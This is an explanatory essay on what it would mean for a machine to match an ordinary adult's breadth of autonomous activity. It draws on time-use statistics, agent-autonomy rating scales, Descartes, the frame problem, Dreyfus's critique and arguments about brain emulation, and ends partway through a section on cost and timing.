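# Whether machines can ever match the breadth of autonomous human activity, and why the question is often set aside

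## What would it mean for a machine to match the breadth of human activity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people do with their minds. Some of these machines surpass every human at one activity, such as the board game Go. Others, especially the language models that write text and computer code, handle many kinds of work. Nobody has yet built a machine that can do everything an ordinary person does on its own, and researchers disagree about whether anybody could. Many philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters carry on with their work without answering that question. To judge whether they are right to do so, we need a fairly exact idea of what the machine would have to match.

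### An adult's week

Suppose a forty-year-old woman does the billing for a dental practice and lives with her six-year-old son. She works Monday to Friday. On Tuesday evening the dishwasher leaks, and she finds the split hose, buys another and fits it. On Wednesday she drives her father to a hospital appointment, and while he is with the doctor she argues on the phone with a city clerk about a parking fine. On Thursday she goes to her bookkeeping class. On Friday her son says he hates school, and she has to find out whether he is ill, bullied or just tired. All week she has been wondering whether to take a better-paid job that would leave her less time for her father, and nobody has told her how to weigh the money against the time.

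The hours below describe an average week for people aged 35 to 44. They are daily averages from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), multiplied by seven. Interviewers for the survey telephoned about 6,100 people during 2025 and asked what each had done the day before. The examples come from the survey's definitions and from the Bureau's *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025), the list its coders use to classify the answers.

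| Kind of activity | Hours a week, ages 35 to 44 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work and looking for work | 33.8 | main job, second job, job interviews |
| Running the household | 13.9 | laundry, cooking, repairing furniture or a car, managing money |
| Caring for household members | 8.6 | bathing a child, helping with homework, getting medical care |
| Buying goods and using services | 5.0 | groceries, banking, paying fines |
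| Volunteering, civic duties and religion | 1.2 | jury duty, voting, worship |
| Calls, post and messages | 0.8 | calls to friends, to salespeople, to officials |
| Caring for people outside the household | 0.6 | a relative's paperwork, lifts, house repairs |
| Classes and study | 0.6 | evening courses, homework, registration |

Sleep, washing, meals and leisure fill nearly all the rest. The averages mix people who have jobs and children with people who have neither, so the woman's figures for work and childcare would be higher. Across all ages, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that employed people average about 35 hours of work a week and parents average nine and a half hours looking after children at home.

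The unpaid work of running the household, caring and shopping takes up 28 hours of this week, against 34 for paid work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics developed the survey to measure such unpaid labour. Most of it has a paid counterpart, since people hire cleaners, child-minders and mechanics, but few employers expect one person to do all these jobs. The activities also overlap. Adults who live with a child under 13 spend 5.1 hours a day with the child in their care while mainly doing something else, such as cooking. The hardest item in the woman's week, her decision about the job, barely shows up in the survey. The coders would have to record it as household planning or as "relaxing, thinking", or it would go unrecorded because she was mainly doing something else at the time.

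Breadth, which much of the AI literature calls generality, is the range of different kinds of activity a system can manage. Autonomy is the degree to which it acts without outside direction. The two are easy to confuse in the woman's case because she has plenty of both, but a machine can have one with hardly any of the other. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) compare two imagined programs. One has only a calculator and works through sums in the background all day, unsupervised. The other has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. The calculator program is more autonomous but much narrower.

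Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy to give a system, and can give very little to a very capable one. *Separating Capability from Permission* makes the same distinction by rating capability and autonomy separately.

This 2026 framework rates what an agent can do alone and treats what an organisation lets it do alone as a further decision. A machine that asks permission at every step may therefore be obeying its makers, so its caution is poor evidence of what it could do alone.

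The question is about human-scale autonomy, which means acting without direction across the range of activities that an ordinary adult manages over years, including choosing among them.

### What counts as an agent

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Computer scientists have used the word in many ways since the 1970s, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that it still has no standard definition. OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model's control over its own steps and tools.

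The most useful starting point is the definition in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996), which was written to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. By this definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally alter what it reads next, and it stops after each run until somebody starts it again. A spell-checker that a writer runs after finishing a document fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might pass.

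A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. They accepted this result and put the thermostat at the low end of a range, with one or two senses, a single action and an "absurdly simple control structure". People are at the high end, with several senses, many possible actions and conflicting drives. Since so little is needed to count as an agent, the more interesting question is how much separates the thermostat from the woman with the leaking dishwasher.

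Franklin and Graesser also held that a system may be an agent in some environments and not in others. A robot whose only sensors are cameras, for example, is not an agent in the dark. To match the breadth of the woman's week, a machine would therefore have to be an agent in her kitchen, in the hospital car park and on the phone to the city clerk.

The "agenda" in their definition may be drives that evolved, as in animals, or goals that a designer put in. So a goal-directed system is any system, including both the thermostat and the woman, whose behaviour serves to bring about some outcome, whoever chose that outcome.

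### Three dimensions of autonomy

*Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) treats autonomy as "not an all-or-nothing property" and splits it into three dimensions, which allows a finer measure of the distance between machines and humans. Margaret Boden, who worked on the philosophy of AI at the University of Sussex, started from two conflicting intuitions. One is that a creature has little autonomy if it merely reacts to its surroundings, which is how Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, explained an ant's wandering path. The other, held by the builders of insect-like robots, is that a machine has little autonomy if it follows a plan stored inside it.

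One is how much a creature's own history shapes its responses. A simple thermostat reacts only to the present temperature. The woman's response to a leak depends on what she has repaired before, and her response to her son's complaint depends on six years of knowing him. Boden noted that the more one creature's past differs from another's, the more individual its behaviour will look.

Another aspect of autonomy is how far a system generated its own controlling mechanisms, rather than having them imposed from outside. Boden illustrates this with a computer simulation of flocking. Each simulated bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches its speed to that of its neighbours, and moves towards the middle of the nearby group. The flock parts around an obstacle and closes up again behind it, although none of the three rules is about flocks.

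The last dimension is the extent to which a creature can reflect on what directs it and selectively change it. For example, a person might notice that she agrees to every extra shift, and stop doing so. Boden thought that artificial ants were irrelevant here and that neural networks could not help, so she looked to the planning programs of earlier AI. Language models are neural networks that can work through a problem step by step in words, which casts doubt on that part of her argument but not on the dimension itself.

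The contentious requirement is that a machine generate its own goals. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, in which an agent chooses how to pursue goals set by others, from strong autonomy, in which it can also define and revise its goals and values. The stronger notion goes back to Kant, for whom a moral agent decides the principles of its own actions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) contains a rival test, under which an agent is autonomous if nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, even if an owner wrote all of them at the start. If the owner can still revoke or override them, the agent is only a delegate.

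There is good reason not to judge autonomy solely by where goals come from. People don't choose all of their own drives either. Evolution, parents and schools supply many of them, and anyone who disqualified a machine for having a designer's goals would have to explain why an upbringing is different. The absence of a master is also a poor measure of ability. Nobody controls a thermostat left running in an abandoned house, but it can do no more than it could before. Unlike the thermostat, the woman can reconsider her aims and decide, for example, that a higher salary is no longer the point. This capacity to choose and revise goals is the part of strong autonomy worth testing for.

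### Four scales and three machines

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turned such ideas into ratings. They compared seven definitions of an agent, including Franklin and Graesser's, and identified four properties that vary by degree: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapted their autonomy scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. In their scale, the "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or a group of people.

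| Level | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Performs no task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the others | Masters one task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close relatives |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take over | Masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games |
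| 3 | Does most tasks alone; the principal still contributes to critical decisions | Works across domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic |
| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Works across most domains of human cognitive tasks |
| 5 | Does every task with no oversight or control | Performs all human cognitive tasks in all domains |

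Efficacy is the power to affect an environment, and it depends on how much the agent can change and on where it acts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments where the agent works through human intermediaries, and physical ones. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in all of them. Any other agent's score is its level of impact (1 for constrained, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) plus the number for its environment (1 for simulated, 2 for human-mediated, 3 for physical), minus 1. A robot with constrained impact in the physical world therefore scores 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, the same as a program with comprehensive control of a simulation.

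Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, to pursuing a single goal directly, to balancing and ordering many subgoals. At level 5, the agent can also generate its own goals and interpret vague ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate this range by noting that turning off a light is easier than finding a suitable life partner.

They then rated some real systems. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy because it picks its moves unaided, but people start and end the games and deal with technical faults. It gets 1 for efficacy because it acts only on a simulated board, and 2 for goal complexity because its only aim is to win, but winning takes a long sequence of moves. It also gets 1 for generality.

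A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy because it drives without human control, though it may contact remote staff for help in unusual cases. It also scores 4 for efficacy, because its actions on the road are physical and hard to undo, and 4 for goal complexity, because it trades off safety, speed and comfort while planning a route. It scores only 2 for generality because it only drives.

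Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, has the opposite profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated it with tools such as a web browser attached, and gave it 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality, where it scores higher than the car. These ratings apply to those particular versions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools, a memory or a different environment can change a model's profile a great deal.

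The autonomy rating measures the share of a system's tasks that it does alone, not the range of those tasks. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both rated 3, which means that each does most of its tasks alone, but AlphaGo's tasks are moves in one game, while Claude's include translation, programming and operating a computer. The Waymo car's rating of 4 likewise covers all of driving but not deciding why to make a journey. For human-scale autonomy, a machine would need high ratings for both autonomy and generality on the same long list of activities.

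### Where the adult falls

The woman described in the opening does not score 5 on every measure. Her employer at the dental practice makes the final decisions on important matters, which suggests an autonomy level of 3 or 4. At home nobody directs her, and her autonomy is close to 5, within the limits that the law and her family set. Her efficacy is 4, the same as the car's, because she acts in the physical world but lacks the nearly full control of it that level 5 requires. Her goal complexity is the clearest case for a 5, because "Look after Dad" is about as vague as an objective can be and she works out for herself what it requires.

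| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| The adult | 3 to 5 | 4 | 5 | about 4 |

Surprisingly, an ordinary adult does not reach Level 5 for generality, which covers every cognitive task in every domain. Most adults cannot plan a course of chemotherapy, translate Finnish or prove theorems in topology, and nobody can do everything the level requires. Level 5 describes what people can do collectively. An ordinary adult belongs at Level 4, or at Level 3 on a stricter view of what counts as operating successfully in a domain. A machine could therefore match an ordinary adult's breadth of thought without being "fully general" in this sense.

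It could also be fully general and still be unable to do everything she does in a week, because the scale counts only cognitive tasks. The survey gives some idea of how much that leaves out. People aged 15 and over average 1.99 hours a day on household activities. Housework, food preparation and gardening account for 1.46 of those hours. Household management, the part a program without a body could most easily take over, accounts for 0.17, or about ten minutes. Much of childcare is also physical. Women who live with a child under six spend 2.8 hours a day on childcare as their main activity, including 1.3 hours of physical care such as bathing and feeding. For men, the figures are 1.7 hours and 38 minutes.

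Definitions of machine generality commonly leave out physical skills or make them optional. Lassiter and Bent explain that on the AGI scale of Morris and colleagues, one of several competing definitions of artificial general intelligence, physical skills add to a system's generality but aren't required. One argument for this choice is that a sufficiently general mind might learn to control a robot, in which case it lacks only the equipment. Another is that a machine could delegate physical work as people do, for example by hiring a plumber. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has separate codes for repairs that people do themselves and repairs that they pay for.

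Neither point shows that a machine can match the breadth of human activity. Controlling a body in an unfamiliar kitchen may be a separate, hard ability that a machine would have to demonstrate and that skill with words would not supply. A machine that hired people for everything physical would be relying on their breadth to get through the week. That may be good enough for many purposes, but it is different from doing what she does.

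Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cover physical action under efficacy, so their four scales together describe the woman better than the generality scale does alone. The scales account for time mainly through the length of the plans a goal requires, and no level represents keeping a household going for ten years. Lassiter and Bent organise their survey around five dimensions, and two come closer to covering this: learning and adaptation, and temporal coherence, meaning that a system stays consistent in memory, context and intent. A machine that did each item in the table of hours once, on request, would have shown breadth, but to show human-scale autonomy it would have to keep all of them going, notice which one needed attention, and neglect some when another mattered more.

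### Possible, built, and by when

People often conflate three questions about a machine that matches the breadth of human activity: whether it is possible in principle, whether anyone will build one, and when.

Something is possible in principle if logic, mathematics and the laws of nature do not rule it out, however much it would cost or however long it would take. Whether anyone will build it also depends on money, demand, law and taste. Buyers might prefer a dozen narrow machines to one broad one, and developers who could make a fully autonomous system might choose not to. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* argues against making one, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call full autonomy undesirable unless the system's powers are limited, its effects are contained and its behaviour is reliably in line with what people want. If governments acted on such arguments, the machine might never be built,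 but it would still be possible in principle.

The logic runs in one direction. If the machine is impossible, nobody will build it and there is no date to forecast. If somebody builds it, it was possible. But a person can be sure that it is possible and have no view at all about the date. Written as probabilities, the relation is:

P(built by year T) = P(possible) × P(ever built, if possible) × P(built by T, if ever built)

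Suppose someone puts these probabilities at 90, 50 and 40 per cent, which multiply to 18 per cent. Anyone who heard only the final figure might think that person was sceptical about machines, when most of the doubt is about what people will choose to do and how soon.

Setting a question aside means proceeding without an answer to it, for a stated reason. This is different from denying that a machine could ever live the woman's week, a claim that a working machine would refute. Someone who sets the question aside claims only that the current work can go on without an answer, so a critic has to challenge the reason given. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, propose stricter oversight for agents with higher ratings, and a regulator could apply that rule to a Waymo car or a language model without settling whether anything will ever reach the top of all four scales.

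People who set aside the question of human-scale autonomy generally do so because they think that it is too poorly defined to answer, that nothing practical depends on the answer, or that nobody can predict the answer.

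## Can one machine cope with every kind of situation?

The French philosopher René Descartes thought that no machine could get through a week like the woman's, and he published his reason in 1637. In Part V of *A Discourse on Method*, he treated the bodies of people and animals as machines and said that nobody could tell a perfect mechanical ape from a real one. But he thought people could recognise a mechanical human being, because it could not arrange its words to suit whatever they said to it, as even the dullest person can. It might do some things better than any of us, but it would fail at others because it would be working from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

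His explanation of why it would fail runs roughly as follows:

1. Reason is a "universal instrument", which people can use on every occasion.
2. A machine has only its parts, and these need a particular arrangement for each particular action.
3. Life calls for a vast number of different actions.
4. No machine could, in practice, contain that many arrangements.
5. Therefore no machine could act in all the occurrences of life as people do.

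The argument rests on the number of possible situations. Suppose that what the woman should do on a given evening depends on twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether her son has a fever and whether the hardware shop is still open. These facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, which is just over a million, and forty such facts can combine in about a trillion. Nobody could build a separate mechanism for each combination. Descartes also saw why a machine's success at one thing is poor evidence of breadth, pointing out that a clock measures time more exactly than any person does.

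Descartes called it "morally impossible" for a machine to hold enough arrangements for every kind of situation. Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines*, takes this to mean impossible for all practical purposes. Descartes used "moral certainty" for our confidence in everyday matters that we never doubt, although we know they could conceivably be false. On this reading, his claim was empirical, and later engineering could prove it wrong. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, goes further, arguing that Descartes never doubted that some machine could imitate all our behaviour, at least if God built it, and denied only that the machine would be acting for reasons of its own. On either interpretation, the argument leaves such a machine possible in principle.

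### Turing's universal machine

The premise that each action needs its own arrangement fairly described seventeenth-century clocks, fountains and mills, but *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) described a machine that does not need a separate arrangement for each action.

Alan Turing, a British mathematician, began with a simple imaginary device. A paper tape divided into squares runs through it, and the device reads one square at a time. It has a fixed number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table lists what the device writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. One of his examples prints the sequence 010101... for ever and needs only four states. In the first state it prints a 0 and moves right, in the second it moves right again, in the third it prints a 1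 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first.

Descartes would have recognised this picture, because a different sequence needs a different table and therefore a different machine. But Turing realised that one can write the table itself on a tape. He converted the table for 010101... into a string of letters and then into one long number, which begins 3133253117. His universal machine starts with a description of this kind on its tape. It keeps track of the described machine's state and tape, looks up the matching rule, writes down the result, and repeats, so it prints whatever the described machine would have printed. The same universal machine can print a different sequence if it is given a different description.

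Turing argued that his machines could do anything a person can do by "a definite method", as *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* puts it. If an "arrangement" means a piece of hardware, one arrangement is enough for all such methods. A laptop, for example, can run a spreadsheet and then a chess program without anybody rewiring it.

Descartes could reply by replacing "arrangement" with "procedure". A universal machine carries out any procedure that somebody gives it, but it comes with no procedure for responding to a child who says he hates school. If programmers had to write one for every combination of circumstances, they would face the same trillion cases as the builders of mechanisms, and they could not write any for situations they failed to foresee. The machine needs a procedure that produces sensible behaviour in situations its programmers never thought about.

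Early AI researchers tried to write a program that could reason about any subject. The General Problem Solver, by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, compared the current state of the world with a goal and looked for actions that would reduce the difference. Wheeler presents this kind of general-purpose reasoning as the natural modern answer to Descartes, but he rejects it because it runs into the frame problem.

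### The frame problem

Suppose a household robot stores its knowledge as a list of sentences and reasons from them by logic. The list includes "the cup is in the cupboard" and "the cup is blue". One of the robot's rules is that after it moves an object to a place, the object is in that place. When the robot moves the cup to the table, it also has to work out whether the cup is still blue.

A person would find the question silly, but the robot cannot answer it. Its rule covers only position, and nothing on its list rules out a cup changing colour when it is moved. The designer has to add that moving an object leaves its colour alone, that painting it leaves its position alone, and so on. With M actions and N properties, she needs almost M × N such statements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. For a kitchen with 200 actions and 1,000 properties, she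 would have to write nearly 200,000 statements about what each action leaves unchanged.

The obvious remedy is a general rule that everything stays the same unless there is evidence that it has changed. This rule has endless exceptions; for example, the cup does change colour if the robot moves it into a pot of paint. Ordinary logic cannot express such a rule, because in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers spent much of the 1980s and 1990s devising logics that let a program withdraw conclusions, and this narrow version of the frame problem is now more or less solved.

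Philosophers took up a wider version of the problem. Suppose there is a spoon in the cup. When the robot lifts the cup, the spoon moves too, so the robot needs to find its sentence about the spoon among the millions on its list and update it. Checking them all would take far too long. Many programs update only the facts that their designers expected to change, which is fast but misses the spoon. The designer might tell the robot to check only what is relevant, but relevance depends on the job. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now bare. So the robot needs rules for deciding what is relevant to which job, then rules for recognising which of those rules apply, and so on without end.

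Daniel Dennett's philosophy paper *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) describes three robots with this problem. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first robot sees that the battery is on a wagon and pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. When the bomb goes off, this robot has only just proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot sorts side effects into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it is still adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore when the bomb explodes.

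People do not behave like this. Dennett's example is making a midnight sandwich, which depends on knowing that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle and that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. We use such facts without reciting them, and we act differently if someone tells us that the turkey is poisoned. Dennett concluded that anyone who wants to explain thinking faces the frame problem, and that AI researchers deserve credit for discovering it. If thinking is a physical process, then some physical process can pick out relevant facts well enough for everyday tasks.

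The words "well enough" matter because people overlook spoons too, so a machine could match an adult and still make an adult's mistakes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a designer given this standard still does not know what the machine should consider and what it should ignore. He was right, but his objection is about how to build the machine, and it does not raise the standard the machine has to meet.

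Some machines avoid the frame problem by being narrow. Wheeler describes a robot cricket built by the biologist Barbara Webb. A female cricket finds a mate by following his song. Her eardrum vibrates more on the side nearer the sound, and she moves towards that side. Two nerve cells link her ears to her movements, and they respond only to the rhythm of her own species' song, so other sounds do not affect where she goes. A robot built this way never has to work out what is relevant, because it can react to only one thing. But a machine made of such mechanisms would need one for each of life's situations, which Descartes thought impossible. Wheeler therefore sees a dilemma, because a general-purpose reasoner cannot pick out the relevant facts from all those it has, while a collection of specialized mechanisms covers too few situations.

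The dilemma is less severe if human reason is not universal. Wheeler points out that an instrument for "all kinds of situations" may only work in many kinds, and that human reason might be a set of specialised skills with gaps between them. That fits the woman in our example, who cannot plan a course of chemotherapy. But she still has a great many skills, and must pick the right one when her son starts to cry.

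### Dreyfus's case against rules

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, argued from the 1970s until his death in 2017 that people cope with different kinds of situations without following rules, and that programmers could not reproduce this ability by writing rules. His books *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) were the best-known philosophical attack on AI.

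One of Dreyfus's arguments was that relevance rules lead to a regress. A rule applies only in the right context, and if a program recognises contexts using further rules, those rules also apply only in the right context, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought a person avoids the regress because she is already involved in a situation, which makes some things stand out to her before she starts to reason. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, explains that Dreyfus traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that intelligent behaviour depends on internal representations of the world.

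He also argued from skill. He and his brother Stuart described five stages of expertise. A beginner at chess follows rules, such as counting the value of the pieces, but a grandmaster looks at the board and sees what to do. In social life, too, people usually know what gift would suit an occasion without consulting a principle, and they would probably give a bad one if asked. Dreyfus thought such know-how comes from living in a body among other people. The woman fitting the new dishwasher hose stops turning the clamp when it feels tight enough, but she could not write down how tight that is.

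The most damaging reply appears in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They accepted that Dreyfus had found a real weakness in programs that reason from explicit facts and rules, but thought the weakness lay in that way of programming rather than in computers themselves. They joked that a more accurate title for his book would have been *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*. They also complained that he never explained how the grandmaster comes to think of the right move.

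The reply works because "following rules" can mean two things. Every computer follows rules for handling ones and zeros, but it need not contain rules about gifts or hoses, just as a brain need not contain sentences about them even though its cells obey the laws of chemistry. Dreyfus's argument shows at most that nobody can write down the rules about gifts. To conclude that no computer could choose a good gift, he would also have to show that writing down those rules is the only way to give a machine the skill.

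For several decades it was the main method available, and the results support him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the charge that the successes of rule-based AI came in narrow domains such as chess, or in miniature worlds, where the programmers had worked out beforehand everything that could be relevant. The roboticist Rodney Brooks instead built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings without a store of sentences. Dreyfus thought that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded only to fixed features of their environment.

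### What training changed

A language model instead gets its abilities from written language. Its developers write a program that predicts the next word of a text and adjusts billions of internal numbers whenever the prediction is poor. They run it over an enormous quantity of writing on every subject, and never write rules about gifts, cups or spoons.

In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) describes asking ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the other three. It answered that the table would tilt towards the short leg and that gravity would move the roll towards the lower side. A programmer is very unlikely to have prepared for this question, and the model could not answer every question from memory alone. Rothschild points out that there is not enough text in the world to supply a ready-made answer to everything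 people ask, and that even choosing a stored passage that fits a new question takes a good deal of inference.

He concludes that language models are the only AI systems that reason well across many domains, such as place, number and other people's motives. He attributes this to how compact language is. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, only slightly more than the 2.5 or so needed for half a minute of low-quality video. A written description leaves out nearly everything except what people care about, so a program has far fewer possibilities to consider.

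Modern language models also handle relevance differently from Dennett's robots. They use a design called the transformer, which represents each word as a list of numbers. To measure how relevant one word is to another, the model multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose, with unrealistically short lists, that "lifted" is (2, 1), "spoon" is (3, 0) and "Tuesday" is (0, 1). Then "spoon" scores 2×3 + 1×0 = 6 against "lifted", while "Tuesday" scores 2×0 + 1×1 = 1, so "spoon" has more influence on what the model writes next. Training sets the numbers, and they change with the surrounding words, so the same word can be important in one sentence and negligible in another.

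This procedure stops the regress because the model performs the same calculation in every context, without needing a rule for which facts matter and then another rule for choosing that rule. The calculation finishes in a predictable time. The model may still give the wrong thing too much weight, and no theorem guarantees that it will take the spoon into account. But these models do get started, which the frame problem was supposed to prevent any general-purpose machine from doing.

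*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) argues that a language model, by producing one word after another, can carry out any procedure that a computer can, and that training on ordinary language makes those procedures easier to call up. Turing had already described a universal machine in 1936. Training adds a way to get a suitable procedure by describing the situation in plain words, even if nobody has written that procedure beforehand.

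Descartes's language test has therefore lost most of its power to expose a machine, since language models now routinely arrange words to suit whatever people say. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) maintains that his wider argument still holds, because language models often fail when the context or setting changes, just as he predicted. Such failures are real, but they do not fit his explanation. He expected a machine to fail wherever it lacked a part made for the purpose, and a language model has no part made for tilting tables. Its errors show that it is unreliable, as people can be, so the important question is how often it fails and at what.

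*Machines of Meaning* (2024) raises a different difficulty, which it calls the "prediction frame problem". A model learns from a fixed body of text, but the world keeps changing. The paper concludes that such models cannot learn incrementally. That is too strong if it means that they cannot use anything new, because a model can reason about an invented tool that a user describes in a prompt. But reading the prompt does not change the numbers set during training. The woman who replaces a hose is better at it the next time. To get the same benefit, the model needs retraining or some record of what it did.

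Another worry is that people do much of the selecting of relevant facts for the machine. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents the frame problem to language models as a written prompt. Anyone who writes such a prompt has already picked a handful of facts out of a room that contains thousands. Rothschild's explanation of why language helps has the same implication, since people make a description compact by judging what to leave out. A machine alone in the kitchen would have to select the relevant facts itself from what its cameras and microphones picked up.

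### Which parts of Dreyfus's case survive

Dreyfus was right that nobody could write down the rules for common sense, but wrong to conclude that a computer could therefore never have it, because training can produce a skill that its trainers cannot describe. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes this point with Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story who carves an ox with effortless precision. A list of if-then rules for every wrist angle and degree of force would never be complete. Roboticists had little success with such lists and made their breakthroughs by letting robots learn through trial and error and by imitating people.

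Some of Dreyfus's followers think his objection still applies to language models. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) argues that a transformer reduces relevance to a calculation, whereas things are relevant to a person because she cares how they turn out. It adds that models can handle uncertainty by assigning probabilities, but cannot handle ambiguity, which requires judgement from someone with something at stake.

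If the question is what a machine can do, this objection matters only where caring affects behaviour. Caring makes little difference when a user asks about a leaking hose, because the request determines what is important, but it could make a large difference when nobody has asked anything. The woman hears water dripping during a phone call and gets up to look, because it is her floor. A machine might do the same if its designers gave it the standing goal of looking after the house. Skill with words does not show whether it could also decide which of its goals deserved attention that evening, or give one up, which would take strong autonomy.

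Language models also leave his argument about the body unrefuted. A model can explain how to replace the hose, but it learned this from the descriptions of people, who left out what they could not put into words. When someone tightens the clamp by feel, or holds a struggling child still while looking at a cut, movement and touch continuously guide each other. *Transforming Agency* (2024) notes that researchers have extended the transformer to robots through models that connect vision, language and action, and suggests that these might learn skilful coping with the physical world. Robots have already gained some dexterity through trial and error, so the difficulty of putting bodily skill into words is no longer a good reason to think machines cannot acquire it. But a model's ability to write essays and hold conversations is not evidence that a machine could do the housework.

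Dreyfus also made the stronger claim that intelligence in general grows out of bodily skill, so a machine without a body would have no common sense at all. That claim has held up less well. A program that has never touched a table gave a sensible answer about a tilting one. His defenders can reply that the program learned from the writing of people who had bodies. That is true, but it means that a machine can acquire a good deal of common sense from what people write.

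### The arguments from evolution and from brain emulation

Descartes and Dreyfus failed to rule the machine out, but that does not show that it is possible. There are two direct arguments that it is, and the philosopher David Chalmers set out versions of both in *The Singularity* (2010).

One argument starts from the fact that people exist. Evolution, without plan or understanding, produced human beings out of ordinary matter, so some arrangement of matter can manage the full range of human activity. Dennett (1994), in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, similarly argued that robots might become conscious because we are conscious and are "a sort of robot ourselves". The inference is safer for breadth of activity than for consciousness, because anyone can observe what people do.

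Descartes would have rejected the premise, because he believed that the rational soul could not come from matter and that God must have created it separately. Anyone who shares this belief can resist the argument. But if people are wholly physical, then matter can cope with as many kinds of situations as people do.

It does not follow that a computer can cope with every kind of situation. Wheeler distinguishes several things that Descartes might have meant by a machine, and the broadest is any material system that runs by blind physical causes. People and thunderstorms are both machines in that sense. The machines that engineers build from metal and silicon are a much smaller class, and perhaps only a machine made of living tissue can cope with so much. The argument from evolution cannot rule this out, because its only example is alive.

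Brain emulation is meant to close that gap. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes how it might work. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, use the scan to model how each part affects the others, and run the model on a computer connected to a real or simulated body. If the model were accurate enough, the computer would behave as a person does.

Emulating a brain has an advantage over trying to program common sense, because nobody would have to write procedures for unforeseen situations or work out how people judge relevance. The copy would handle such situations and recognise what is relevant in the same way the brain does. Dreyfus's point about the body means that the emulation would also need hands and senses, or good simulations of them, but it gives no reason why engineers could not supply them.

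The argument depends on the premise that a computer can calculate what a brain does closely enough. Its supporters appeal to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They also cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) replies that this establishes nothing, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that produces general intelligence. The theorems cannot settle the matter alone, because they apply to a brain only if a function of the kind they cover can describe its behaviour.

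The phrase "closely enough" makes the argument easier to defend, though, because an emulation of the woman would not have to predict what she will do next Tuesday. It could diverge from her within seconds and still be able to repair a dishwasher and comfort a child. A critic therefore has to show that no calculation could produce the general competence that brains have, not just that brains are too complicated to forecast. Unless a critic shows this, a person who accepts that people are physical has good reason to think that human-scale autonomy is possible in principle for some artificial system, and somewhat weaker reason to think that it is possible for a digital computer.

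### Why possibility implies no cost or date

An example from Russell and Norvig shows how little this settles. A computer with *k* bits of storage can hold exactly 2ᵏ different programs. At least one of them must be as good as any other, and one could find it by testing them all. They concede that this might not be feasible when *k* is large, but *k* does not have to be very large. A thousand bits can store only about one sentence of text, yet the number of possible programs of that size has 302 digits, so nobody will ever find the best one by testing them all.

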